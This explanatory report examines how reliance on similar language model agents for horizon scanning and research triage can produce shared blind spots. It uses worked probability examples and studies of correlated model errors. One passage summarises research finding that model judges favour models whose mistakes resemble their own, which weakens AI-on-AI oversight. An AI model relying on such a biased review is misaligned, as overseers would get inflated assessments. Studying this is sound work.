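# Risks of delegating horizon scanning and research triage to language model agents

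## What are horizon scanning and research triage, and what do agents take over?

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Governments scan for new diseases, new technologies and invasive species, and companies scan for new rivals and rules. Research triage is a narrower task, often part of horizon scanning, in which a large body of papers or reports is sorted into those a person should read and those to set aside. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on one question, triage is called screening, and reviewers include or exclude titles, abstracts or full texts by stated criteria.

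Horizon scanning and research triage exist because nobody can read everything. Organisations have begun to hand parts of both jobs to language model agents, which are programs that plan steps, use tools such as search engines and act on what the tools return. Any agent will overlook some things, as human staff do. But if many organisations use similar agents, those organisations may all miss the same things, and none could warn the others.

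The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) is a good running example because one small team there does both horizon scanning and research triage, looking for infectious threats every weekday morning. The agency's published procedure, *Epidemic intelligence scanning process*, divides the work into detection, assessment and communication. The team finds most signals on Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a World Health Organization (WHO) platform that collects thousands of articles a day from news media, government websites and news aggregators, translates them and sorts them by disease. The team also scans about 50 other sources. UKHSA's *How the team monitoring new and emerging infectious diseases could help prevent the next pandemic* (2023) lists journal articles and preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, among the team's sources.

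### Weak signals

In *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which follows an issue already identified. Watching for more cases of bird flu is issue-centred, while watching for an illness that nobody has named is exploratory. Exploratory scanning is harder to give to a search tool because there is no name to search for.

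The exploratory scanner hopes to find weak signals, which are early, ambiguous and little-noticed signs of possible change. The term comes from business strategy. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) begins with the oil crisis of the 1970s. Most of the firms caught off guard by that crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, although people had blamed earlier corporate crises on the lack of such systems.

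Ansoff graded signals by how much a manager knows. Mankelwicz and Kitahara set out his scale in five levels in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. At the first level, the manager only senses a threat or opportunity. At the second, the manager knows its source; at the third, the rough nature, size and timing of its effects; at the fourth, the possible responses; and at the fifth, the likely outcome. A weak signal is at level one or two. For a health agency, level one might be a report that something unusual is killing goats in one district. The agency would lose weeks waiting to reach level three, where it would know roughly how fast the disease spreads between people.

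Later writers proposed many more definitions, and *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) reduces 68 of them to the idea that a signal is weaker the further it is from the perceiver's frame of reference. The paper's example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who dismissed the iPhone at its 2007 launch as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know about the subscription model that would get it widely adopted.

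On this account, how weak a signal is depends on both the signal and who perceives it. A report that means nothing to one agency may be plain to another with a veterinarian on its staff, so a group of agencies with varied frames of reference has more chances to catch it. If the agencies all used one model to read reports, they could lose some of that variety. Whether different models share a frame of reference has to be measured, since it doesn't follow from the definition.

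Ansoff also described three filters that can block a signal, which Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) summarise in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*. The surveillance filter consists of the methods an organisation uses to gather information. The mentality filter consists of the mental models its people use to judge that information. The power filter operates when managers ignore or delay news that would reduce their importance. Ilmola and Kuusi add that organisations very rarely record weak signals as they filter them, which makes the lost signals hard to study afterwards. A language model agent replaces much of the surveillance filter and part of the mentality filter but leaves the power filter in place.

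### How an item disappears

Suppose a veterinary laboratory posts a short preprint, in Portuguese, about an unexplained brain disease in goats. One sentence near the end mentions two farm workers in hospital with fever. The paper has to get through six steps before it reaches an official.

The agency first chooses its sources. If the regional server that holds the preprint is not among them, no later step can recover it. Real projects also limit their sources. In *Large Language Model Application for Regulatory Horizon Scanning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could anticipate the final form of a British financial rule against misleading environmental claims. They analysed only text, leaving audio and video for later research, and stopped collecting on 1 January 2024, although the regulator's consultation ran until 26 January. Concerns raised only in a podcast,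 or only in the last three weeks of the consultation, could not appear in the results.

Asking a chatbot where to look shifts that choice to the chatbot. In April 2024, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot what kinds of weak signal warn of outbreaks, and it listed eight, including school absences, drug sales and odd behaviour in animals (*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, 2025). When they asked about spread beyond the first outbreak, it gave a practically identical answer. The list is sensible, and although this was one trial of an old chatbot, it suggests how agencies that ask the same assistant could end up watching the same places.

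The next step is writing the search queries. A search for "novel virus outbreak" will not match a report of "atypical encephalitis in small ruminants", especially if the report is in Portuguese. Van Veen and Ortt had a similar problem when they reviewed research on weak signals. No combination of keywords found more than a handful of relevant papers, and some very relevant ones appeared in only one or two queries. Software that searches by meaning reduces the problem, but someone still has to think of searching for diseases in animals such as goats.

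At the retrieval step, a search tool compares the query with its index and returns a limited number of matches. If it returns fifty and the goat paper ranks eightieth, the search leaves it out. Other material never enters the index. Wintle and colleagues give the examples of events that nobody has yet posted online and documents behind paywalls or on internal networks.

Then a person or a model makes a relevance judgement, a decision on whether a document answers the need. The title and abstract mention only goats, so a screener looking for threats to people could reasonably exclude the paper. If the paper is kept, it still has to be ranked. As a preprint with no press coverage, it may rank below forty reports on dengue, and the official has time for only twenty. Last, a model condenses the paper to three sentences and omits the farm workers, so the official deals with the paper without learning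 the one fact that mattered.

The briefing looks the same after any of these losses. It is a list of things that someone found.

### Counting what goes missing

Recall is the share of the relevant items that a search or screener finds. Precision is the share of the items it passes on that turn out to be relevant. A miss, or false negative, is a relevant item that it did not find or that it set aside. Take a made-up morning with 1,000 articles:

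| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passed to a person | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Set aside | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and precision is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The tool classified 960 of the 1,000 articles correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 96% accuracy even though the tool missed five of the 20 articles the agency wanted.

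Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Staff can work out precision from the fifty articles on the desk. For recall, they also need to know about the five relevant articles in the other pile, which means reading all 950 articles there or a good sample of them. Even then, the table covers only what the search returned, so it leaves out any article on a server that nobody searched.

### People, software and the searcher's bias

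Wintle and colleagues describe how conservation scientists scan by hand. About 25 experts from around the world each submit two to five issues anonymously. The group scores them all, and each member then investigates about five of the surviving issues, usually outside their own speciality. After a workshop, the group scores the issues again and publishes the top 15 in a journal. A review of the first list, from 2009, found that five topics had clearly grown in importance, six had developed moderately, and the other four had hardly developed or had not emerged. One of the five was microplastic pollution, which 77% of the conservation organisations surveyed in 2010 had not heard of. People can therefore spot issues early, but Wintle and colleagues also report that participants gravitate towards well-known issues even when the exercise is meant to find new ones.

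In semi-automated scanning, software gathers the material and people do much of the sorting. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which the Australian government has used since 2006, uses broad keywords such as "disease" or "dead" to collect articles, and registered users promote or demote what it finds. It once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Australia responded by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

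Wintle and colleagues conclude from such systems that AI will increasingly allow "searches uninfluenced by the biases of the manual searcher". They don't test this claim, and their chapter contains reasons to doubt it. Most online search methods need the right keywords, so the searcher must already have some idea of what to look for. The Australian system uses the articles that users mark as junk to train its filter, so the filter will learn the users' blind spots as well as their good judgment.

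The claim is still partly right. Software does not get bored or skip the foreign-language feed, so it removes the bias of a particular searcher on a particular day. But twenty-five experts have different habits, some of which cancel out, while every organisation that uses the same model gets that model's tendencies.

### What the agent does

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. On its own, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. Retrieval fetches outside documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so it can work with news from the same day.

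An agent runs a language model in a loop. For example, an agent told to report unusual animal disease in South America writes a query, reads the results, opens a few of them, searches for a place name it found there, and decides when to stop and write the briefing. Older software filtered what people had asked for, but an agent can also choose what to ask for, so a single model may act at all six steps. Miles and colleagues would keep people in charge of setting the scan's goals, judging what a signal means, and deciding what to do about it.

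Which relevant items are lost depends partly on whether one model or several separate filters handle the middle steps. If six separate filters each keep 95% of the relevant items, and their errors are independent, about 74% get through all six (0.95⁶). A single model doing all six steps would tend to miss the same items at each one, so it would lose fewer in total, and only 5% if its errors overlapped completely. But it would lose the same kind of item every day, and later steps would be unlikely to recover it.

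### Who already works this way

The best figures on adoption come from the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, carried out with the OECD in mid-2025. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 60% of those, about 40% of the whole sample, used it for horizon scanning. Most used it for simple tasks early in a project. Full integration, where the survey places agents, was "very rare". The respondents came from professional foresight networks, so the figures are weak evidence about other organisations. Use has probably grown since the survey.

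In public health, the documented uses are mostly trials. Miles and colleagues, one of whom works at UKHSA, report that the agency has used language models on GDELT, a feed of world news in over 100 languages, to remove duplicates and extract which disease or symptom a story concerns, where and when. Their review also calls this work experimenting, so it may not be routine. Removing duplicates is itself risky, since two reports that seem to describe one outbreak may describe two. UKHSA has also tested language models on restaurant reviews, because most cases of food poisoning are never formally diagnosed, according to Food Safety News' *UKHSA investigates use of AI in outbreak detection* (2025). At the European Commission, Tanev, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Performance of Large Language Models for Event Detection and Extraction*, compared open models with older rule-based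 systems on 854 health news articles.

There is less evidence elsewhere. The study of the British financial rule was an academic trial not run by the regulator. In evidence synthesis, Cochrane, the network that publishes systematic reviews of health research, has set up a study of AI platforms. For government strategy, *Outsmarting uncertainty*, an article from the Queensland University of Technology, claims that one pilot cut staff hours by 60–70% and costs by about 60%. But the pilot concerned scenario planning more than scanning, and the article, which ends by inviting readers to contact the team, gives no count of what the software missed.

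### How many depend on the same tools

EIOS is the clearest case of many users depending on one system. More than 110 member states and around 30 organisations and networks use it, according to a WHO release reproduced in EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* reports that version 2, launched in October 2025, added AI tools for automated analysis and signal detection. All users gained access to it, and the old version became reference-only, according to the EIOS Newsletter (2025). A flaw in how the new version sorts or flags articles could therefore affect all users at once.

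The number of users overstates how much they depend on the system. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, found that 88% of participating countries had put EIOS into routine surveillance within a year of training, but only 24% had become frequent users and 29% used it ad hoc. Countries that used the system also first detected and reported a larger share of health events themselves, but a shared tool that helps them all find more events can still leave them all missing the same ones.

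Only the World Economic Forum survey gives figures for individual language models. Copilot had 22%, ChatGPT 16%, Claude and Gemini 12% each, Perplexity 11% and DeepSeek 7%. These add up to 80% although most respondents used two or more tools, so they appear to be shares of all tools named rather than of respondents. Use is more varied than talk of a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, might suggest, but the survey counts products, which can share underlying models. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so Copilot and ChatGPT may represent one model family. The customised tools used by 12% of respondents may not be independent either, since some of them run on commercial models.

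## When is a shared blind spot worse than separate ones?

Ten agencies that each overlook a fifth of the important items may overlook the same fifth or different ones. If they overlook different items, at least one agency has nearly always seen the item and can warn the rest. The group has a shared blind spot when all or nearly all its members miss the same kind of relevant item. How much worse this is depends on how much their misses overlap and whether the agencies listen to one another.

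### The chance that everyone misses an item

Suppose each of N organisations misses an important item with probability m. If the misses are independent, the chance that all N miss it is mᴺ. For ten organisations with a miss rate of 20%, that is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Real items differ in difficulty. Almost any agent will catch a dengue outbreak in a capital city, but most will miss a Portuguese preprint about goats. Software engineers met the same problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why versions written separately can still fail together. In its model, θ(x) is the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Versions fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for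 practically every input, even if the teams work in complete isolation. With two versions, the chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ(x), so any variation in difficulty makes joint failure more likely.

A group of scanners catches an item if any one of them finds it, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's programs decided by majority vote. If θ(x) is now the chance that an organisation misses item x, the chance that all N organisations miss an important item is the average of θ(x)ᴺ over the important items.

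Suppose a tenth of the important items are hard, and each organisation misses 90% of those. Its overall miss rate stays at 20% if it misses about 12% of the others. All ten organisations then miss a given hard item 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and almost never all miss an easy one, so they all miss about 3.5% of important items. Each organisation's miss rate is the same as before, but joint misses are some 340,000 times as common as they would be if misses were independent.

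These numbers are invented, but a similar model has been fitted to real systems. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial software from 2020 to 2022 that recognised speech, sentiment and facial expressions. In their best fit, roughly a quarter of the examples were about 3.5 times as hard as the average. Ten organisations with that pattern and a 20% miss rate would all miss the same 0.7% or so of items. That is less than 3.5%, but still tens of thousands of times the rate if they missed items independently.

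As with weak signals, difficulty depends on who is looking. Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the faces that all three systems got wrong. In principle, misses could overlap less than they would by chance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes this as better than independence, with one version especially unlikely to fail where the other is likely to. An agency full of veterinarians and an agency full of hospital doctors could each miss 20% of items without both missing the same one.

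### A better agent for everyone

In the next example, all ten organisations have a better agent, and each misses only 10% of important items, half as many as before. This time 8% of items are hard, and each organisation misses 98% of them, along with about 2% of the rest. All ten miss a given hard item 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so about 6.5% of important items go unseen by everyone, nearly double the earlier share.

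The outcome depends on the size of the group:

| Organisations | All miss: independent, 20% each | All miss: some items hard, 20% each | All miss: better agent, 10% each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

The better agent helps when one or two organisations use it, makes no difference with three, and leaves larger groups worse off. Ten attempts will usually find a hard item at least once if the miss rate is 90%, but usually won't if it is 98%.

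The argument therefore holds only if hard items become harder to catch when everyone upgrades. That could happen if organisations dropped old sources, such as a regional mailing list or a well-connected retired colleague, that had each caught a few odd items for different reasons. But if the new agent still missed 90% of the original hard items and made all its gains on the easy ones, joint misses would stay at 3.5% while each organisation's own misses fell by half.

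The available evidence fits this milder case. Toups and colleagues compared systems in groups of three and found that when one improved, on average only 10% of the improvement fell on examples that both of the others got wrong, although such examples made up 27% of the possible improvements. Amazon's sentiment software, for instance, corrected 78 shared failures between 2020 and 2021 but introduced 78 new shared failures. Those gains did little for the group, but they didn't make it worse. The systems were simple classifiers, much older than today's agents.

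### When the overlap matters

Sharing a blind spot with other agencies doesn't change how many items an agency should expect to miss. With 1,000 important items and a 20% miss rate, it expects to miss 200 whether the others miss the same 200 or a different 200. If it never hears from the others, it has no reason of its own to care whether their misses overlap.

It should care if one finder can alert the rest. Let J be the share of items that everyone misses, and let s be the chance that an organisation hears of, and acts on, an item that it missed but somebody else found. The organisation then ends up missing

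J + (1 − s)(m − J).

With no alerts (s = 0), this equals m, and the better agent has the lower value, 10% against 20%. With perfect alerts (s = 1), it equals J, and the old arrangement has the lower value, 3.5% against 6.5%. The two arrangements are equal when s is about 77%, so in this example organisations should prefer the better but more similar agent unless more than that share of alerts gets through.

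Separate blind spots help only if whoever notices an item warns the others and they pay attention, which is hard to achieve. A company may keep its finding secret, and an agency may publish a notice that nobody reads. Ten agencies that flag different things also send one another ten sets of false alarms, which teaches people to ignore alerts. If the agencies use similar agents, the one receiving an alert may screen it with the same model that set the original item aside.

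Even if organisations don't alert each other, a shared blind spot can be worse than separate ones when harm grows faster than the number of organisations that miss a threat. For example, a country that overlooks an outbreak can borrow staff and medicines from neighbours that prepared, but not if they all overlooked it too.

### Measuring the overlap

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how much systems' failures overlap. They divide the observed share of cases that every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the systems' failure rates. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. In one of the speech tests that Toups and colleagues analysed, Microsoft's system failed on 21.7% of examples, IBM's on 25.9% and Google's on 47.2%. If these failures were independent, all three systems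 would fail on 2.7% of examples. They all failed on 12.9%, so the ratio is about 4.9.

A higher ratio does not always mean more harm. In the table above, two organisations that adopt the better agent cut their joint misses from 9.4% to 7.7%, yet their ratio rises from 2.4 to almost 8. This happens because the expected joint miss rate falls faster than the observed rate. With ten organisations, the ratio reaches the hundreds of thousands. The ratio is useful for detecting overlap among systems of similar accuracy, but anyone deciding whether to adopt an agent also needs the joint miss rate.

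Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether shared components raise the ratio. They trained simple classifiers on German credit records and US census data, giving the models either the same training examples or separate samples from the same source. Shared examples usually produced more overlap, but error rates were nearly identical, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on overlap. For images of faces, classifiers built on a shared model called CLIP overlapped less than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the small face dataset. For both images and text, light adaptation that left the shared model unchanged produced more overlap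 than retraining all of it. Later work sometimes overstates these findings. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the study as support for the claim that adopting the same foundation model worsens systemic exclusion, the rejection of one candidate by every decision-maker.

Even exact copies of a program don't always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The computers tolerated 82% of software failures, since many faults appeared only in particular states that the two machines did not share. In a separate experiment, researchers retried a failed program on a slightly altered input, and the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault. Ten agencies that run one model on different sources, with different instructions, may therefore keep some variety in their errors,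 but they would keep little if the model could not recognize why a sick goat matters.

Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions and found that the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. Replacing varied human staff with agents could therefore reduce overlap in some fields. But the models' overlap varied with skin tone. Their joint failure rate was 8.2% above the rate expected if they failed independently for the darkest skin and 1.5% below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. A group of scanning agents could likewise look varied on average and still share a blind spot for one language or one kind of source.

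### What carries over from hiring

Most of the theory of monoculture concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. Under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever its rival does, but the two firms together hire worse people than if both had used their own recruiters.

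Sharing an algorithm causes trouble at the second hire, because the second firm takes the runner-up from a list whose errors have already shaped the first choice. If the second firm uses its own recruiter instead, it gets a fresh opinion on everyone who is left. The theorem's first condition is that this fresh opinion helps, meaning that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second on that list. The other condition is that a firm does better when the rival picking before it is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver has good reason to take it.

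The effect is often small. In one example with three candidates, the loss is about 4%, and in another with three firms, average quality drops from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

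These losses stay small in hiring because, as Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, two firms cannot hire the same person, so even firms with identical rankings must work down the list. Ten firms with twenty vacancies each will hire 200 people under any system. But ten agencies whose officials each have time for twenty items may all read the same twenty, or they may read up to 200 between them. In this respect, scanning is much closer to film awards, which are Hedden and Raghavan's own example of a non-exclusive choice. Every jury can honour the same actor, so juries with one ranking would shut out more actors than juries with several.

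*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the hiring model to many firms and lets applicants choose among offers. Each firm sees a score equal to the applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture all firms see the same score, while under polyculture, where evaluators are separate, each firm's score has its own error. Applicants get a job if their score is high enough for at least one firm, so under polyculture their highest score determines whether they are hired. With many firms and errors that are rarely extreme, almost only the best applicants get jobs under polyculture.

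Monoculture is worse for the firms in this model, but it can help applicants. An applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can take their favourite job. Monoculture also doesn't increase systemic exclusion, because the number of jobs is fixed and only who is rejected changes. It does make some strong applicants more likely to end up without a job. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) reports similar effects with only a few decision-makers.

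Neither reassurance applies to scanning, because preprints have no preference among agencies and no quota guarantees that a certain number will be read. The highest score does play the same role, since one agency's strong interest is enough to start an alert, and it has the same weakness. Hedden and Raghavan describe a later result by Peng and Garg that, when extreme errors are common, polyculture does no better than guessing as the number of firms grows. A large network of agencies with erratic agents could similarly fill its alerts with preprints that scored highly by chance.

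Competition might restore some variety. Hedden and Raghavan expect drug companies with the same algorithm to avoid chasing the same compound, because only one can patent it. A company scanning for new markets has a similar reason to look where its rivals don't, but a public health agency has much less of one. Agents may also respond poorly to such incentives. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which language models playing coordination games stayed as similar as before when the payoffs rewarded being different, whereas people diverged. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the agents' extreme initial agreement could fade because prices, capacity and ratings reacted to their choices. Scanning preprints lacks that price feedback, because a preprint doesn't become more expensive when more agencies read it.

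Hedden and Raghavan's most useful objection is that monoculture need not mean a single narrow judgement. Everyone can share an ensemble, which uses a rule to combine the separate decisions of several models. In their hiring simulations, a shared ensemble did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. In the worked example, if every organisation used an ensemble that flagged whatever any of the ten old agents flagged, each would miss only 3.5% of items, with no alerts needed. All ten organisations would miss the same items but still be better off. However, there would be more false alarms, and somebody would have to maintain ten agents that really differed. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such ensembles are always practical.

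### Dividing up the search

Philosophers of science have long asked whether a community does better when some members pursue an approach that looks second best. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. One method is more promising for any individual, so every rational chemist uses it, and they still haven't found the structure.

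In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n chemists working on it is p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where p is its chance with unlimited chemists and k is how quickly extra chemists help. Suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.3, and p is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 57%. If six use it and four use the other, the chance is 71%, assuming, as Kitcher does, that the two methods can't both succeed. Splitting the group helps because a seventh chemist adds less to the better method than to one nobody else is using. By the same reasoning, a group of agencies could gain if a few used a weaker agent with different habits.

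Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody delivers it. This assumption is reasonable for a molecule but much less so for a weak signal. Others may not believe a minority that spots the goat disease early, which means a low s in the alert model above.

Someone also has to be willing to take the less promising job. The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* explains Kitcher's argument that ambition helps, because scientists who want credit will look for neglected ideas. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, replies that a good division depends on institutions as well as an invisible hand. For public agencies, which gain little from differing from their peers, deliberate assignment seems more realistic.

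Communication can also reduce variety. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between theories and found that, in some contexts, a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results. A few unlucky early experiments can lead a well-connected community to abandon the better theory. Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who always choose what looks best are more likely to identify the better of two options if they learn in separate groups than if they pool everything. Their theorem covers cases where anyone can choose any option regardless of what others choose, so it fits scanning better than hiring. For example, agencies that pooled their records might all stop scanning a regional server after a dull first month.

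Zollman found that less connected communities were slower to reach the right answer. In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he adds that variety can last too long and prevent agreement. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows that the benefit of poor communication disappears under many changes to the model's settings, and a real community can rarely tell which settings describe it. The benefit of temporary variety is more robust. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one, because they explored more possibilities before settling on one. For scanning, this suggests letting agencies choose sources and make first judgements separately, then share whatever they find. Outbreaks are urgent, so the separate stage would have to be short.

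The boldest claim for variety is a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Under its assumptions, a random group of problem solvers from a large pool will almost certainly outperform a group of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers are copies of one another and all get stuck on the same answer. The theorem also assumes that, for any imperfect answer, someone in the pool can improve on it.

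*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the conclusion comes from such assumptions, including the use of clones and the way the theorem selects them, and has little to do with diversity itself. It finds that ability significantly outweighs diversity under more realistic assumptions. This is a serious objection to applying the theorem to committees of people, who are never clones. It is a weaker objection for ten agencies running the same model with the same instructions, which can fairly be described as copies. But the other assumption is doubtful in scanning, because even a varied group may not include an agency that would have stopped at the paper about goats.

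## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Buying a model from a different company helps an agency avoid other agencies' blind spots only if the models make different mistakes. Models from different companies share more mistakes than chance would produce, but researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from hard questions. Most of the evidence concerns exam questions, job applications and forecasts rather than horizon scanning.

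### Why agreement is counted on errors

If two unrelated models each answer 90% of questions correctly, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy will match on only half. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy, even when the models are unrelated.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an earlier measure called error consistency, which removes this effect:

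k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is that share for unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the two 90% models match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A k of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap.

Error consistency does not account for which wrong answer a model gives. Goel and colleagues' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts agreement only when two models choose the same option. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split no longer count as opposite answers. Goel and colleagues calculate the expected value by assuming that a model's errors spread evenly over the wrong options.

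*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

When agents sort papers into relevant and irrelevant, each paper has only one possible wrong answer. Two agents that both misclassify a paper therefore make the same mistake, so Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100%. Error consistency is more useful for triage because it can measure whether agents miss the same papers (CAPA reduces to it when there are two options). High agreement on wrong exam answers is still useful evidence, because it suggests that models go wrong for similar reasons.

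### Exam questions

Kim and colleagues analysed two public leaderboards, which rank models by exam results. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance. The models date from around 2024 or earlier.

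Buying from another company made surprisingly little difference on Helm, where sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the Hugging Face models, which were mostly open, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5. In one unusual case on Helm, a model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so two agencies that each bought one would have thought they had independent suppliers.

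Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. If this holds for scanning, agencies that each pick the best model on the market will end up with agents that make more similar mistakes than if they had picked less carefully.

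Part of the trend may come from the exams. When an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake, and this will happen more often with accurate models. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to right than others, so better models may tend to choose the closer ones.

Shared mistakes also weaken majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and a vote doesn't identify which model to trust. This weakness matters less for a group of scanners, which needs only one member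 to flag an item.

A second model is also a weaker check on the first than it appears. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because errors they shared with the marking model counted as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without a key. A large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a large Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models that made similar mistakes to the judge got higher marks even after adjusting for accuracy. An agency that asks a second model to review the first one's rejected papers could have the same problem.

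In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions, both with high confidence. All four models tested got six of 46 questions wrong. The sample was small, and although wrong answers matched more often than expected, the difference was not statistically significant. Asking the same model again may help even less than asking a different one.

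### Hard questions or similar models?

Kim and colleagues calculate their chance rate as if all wrong options were equally attractive, and Goel and colleagues calculate theirs as if all questions were equally hard. In real exams, both attractiveness and difficulty vary, and variation in difficulty alone can make unconnected systems fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters by reanalysing the same kinds of leaderboard data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the one it challenges. Goel and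 colleagues had judged difficulty a minor factor because the models in their data were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Jo and colleagues then found a problem with their own correction. When they repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlation almost disappeared. The correlation returned as they added models from other companies. With only OpenAI models in the data, the method had treated any question those models got wrong as hard. Very similar models can therefore look independent because there is no different model to compare them with.

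The study concludes that the Helm data cannot settle the question. The 72 models may make mistakes independently once ability and question difficulty are accounted for, or they may be so alike that their shared mistakes make questions look difficult. In the Hugging Face data, which are clearer, the models form two clusters that reflect who built them and how, rather than which subjects they are good at. This suggests that some similarity remains after accounting for ability and difficulty.

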